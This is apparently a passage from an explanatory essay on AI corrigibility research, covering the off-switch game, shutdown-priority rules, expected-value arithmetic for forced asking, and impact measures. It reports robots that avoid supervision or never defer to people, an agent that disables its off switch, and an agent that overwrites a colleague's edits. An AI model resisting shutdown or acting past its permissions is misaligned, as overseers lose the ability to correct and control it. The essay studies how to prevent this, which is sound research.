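*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the game by having the person first send the robot a set of choices between pairs of options, which the robot uses to estimate what the person values. If the person is fully rational, the robot never has reason to avoid supervision. If the person makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that made a single best estimate never deferred. If communicating lowers the payoff, a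 robot without uncertainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational person.

Benavoli and colleagues also found that a common way of collecting people's preferences could weaken deference. Annotators often have to say which of two AI answers is better, even when they cannot compare them. Their choices may then vary from one occasion to the next, and a robot would infer poor judgement and have less reason to defer. The researchers recommend letting people say that they cannot choose.

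For shutdown itself, they no longer rely on learning to produce deference. Instead, an instruction to shut down takes priority over any gain on the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach, ranking obedience first, then access to the off switch, truthfulness, limited side effects and finally the task. The penalty in attainable utility preservation also remains when the robot is certain, which makes it a worse estimate of option value but a better safeguard.

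Whether a fixed rule that makes the robot ask is worth having depends on how often the robot is wrong when it is certain. Suppose the robot is sure that U is 40, and the person errs one time in ten. If the robot is right, asking loses 4 on average. If U is in fact equally likely to be 40 or −30, asking gains 11.5 on average. The rule is therefore worthwhile if the robot's certainty is misplaced more than about 26 per cent of the time. If the bad outcome were −300, the figure would be about 3 per cent. For severe, irreversible actions, a fairly small chance of misplaced certainty justifies the rule, which seems a better argument for it than any claim about what the robot will learn.

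### Whose options and whose learning

Impact measures count what the agent can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility and future tasks protect "the agent's own options". An agent that locked a door and kept the key would lose almost nothing by either measure, even though no one else could get in. Waghmare and Sufi found this problem in their file tests. If an agent edited a file, a colleague added a paragraph, and the agent then restored its saved copy, the file returned exactly to its starting state and the colleague's paragraph was lost.

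The models also differ in who learns. With future tasks, the agent learns what people want next. In the off-switch game, the person knows U from the start, and the robot learns it from the person's decision. In Turner's account, the designers learn that they chose the wrong reward. This discovery is useful only if the agent can still pursue the right goal and the designers can still redirect it. If the agent has disabled its switch, the designers cannot act on what they learned, like a planner who finds out that land is worth developing after signing a covenant against development.

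Rewarding an agent directly for keeping people's options open would bring back the sushi problem, because the agent would have a reason to stop people from making irreversible choices, such as eating the sushi.
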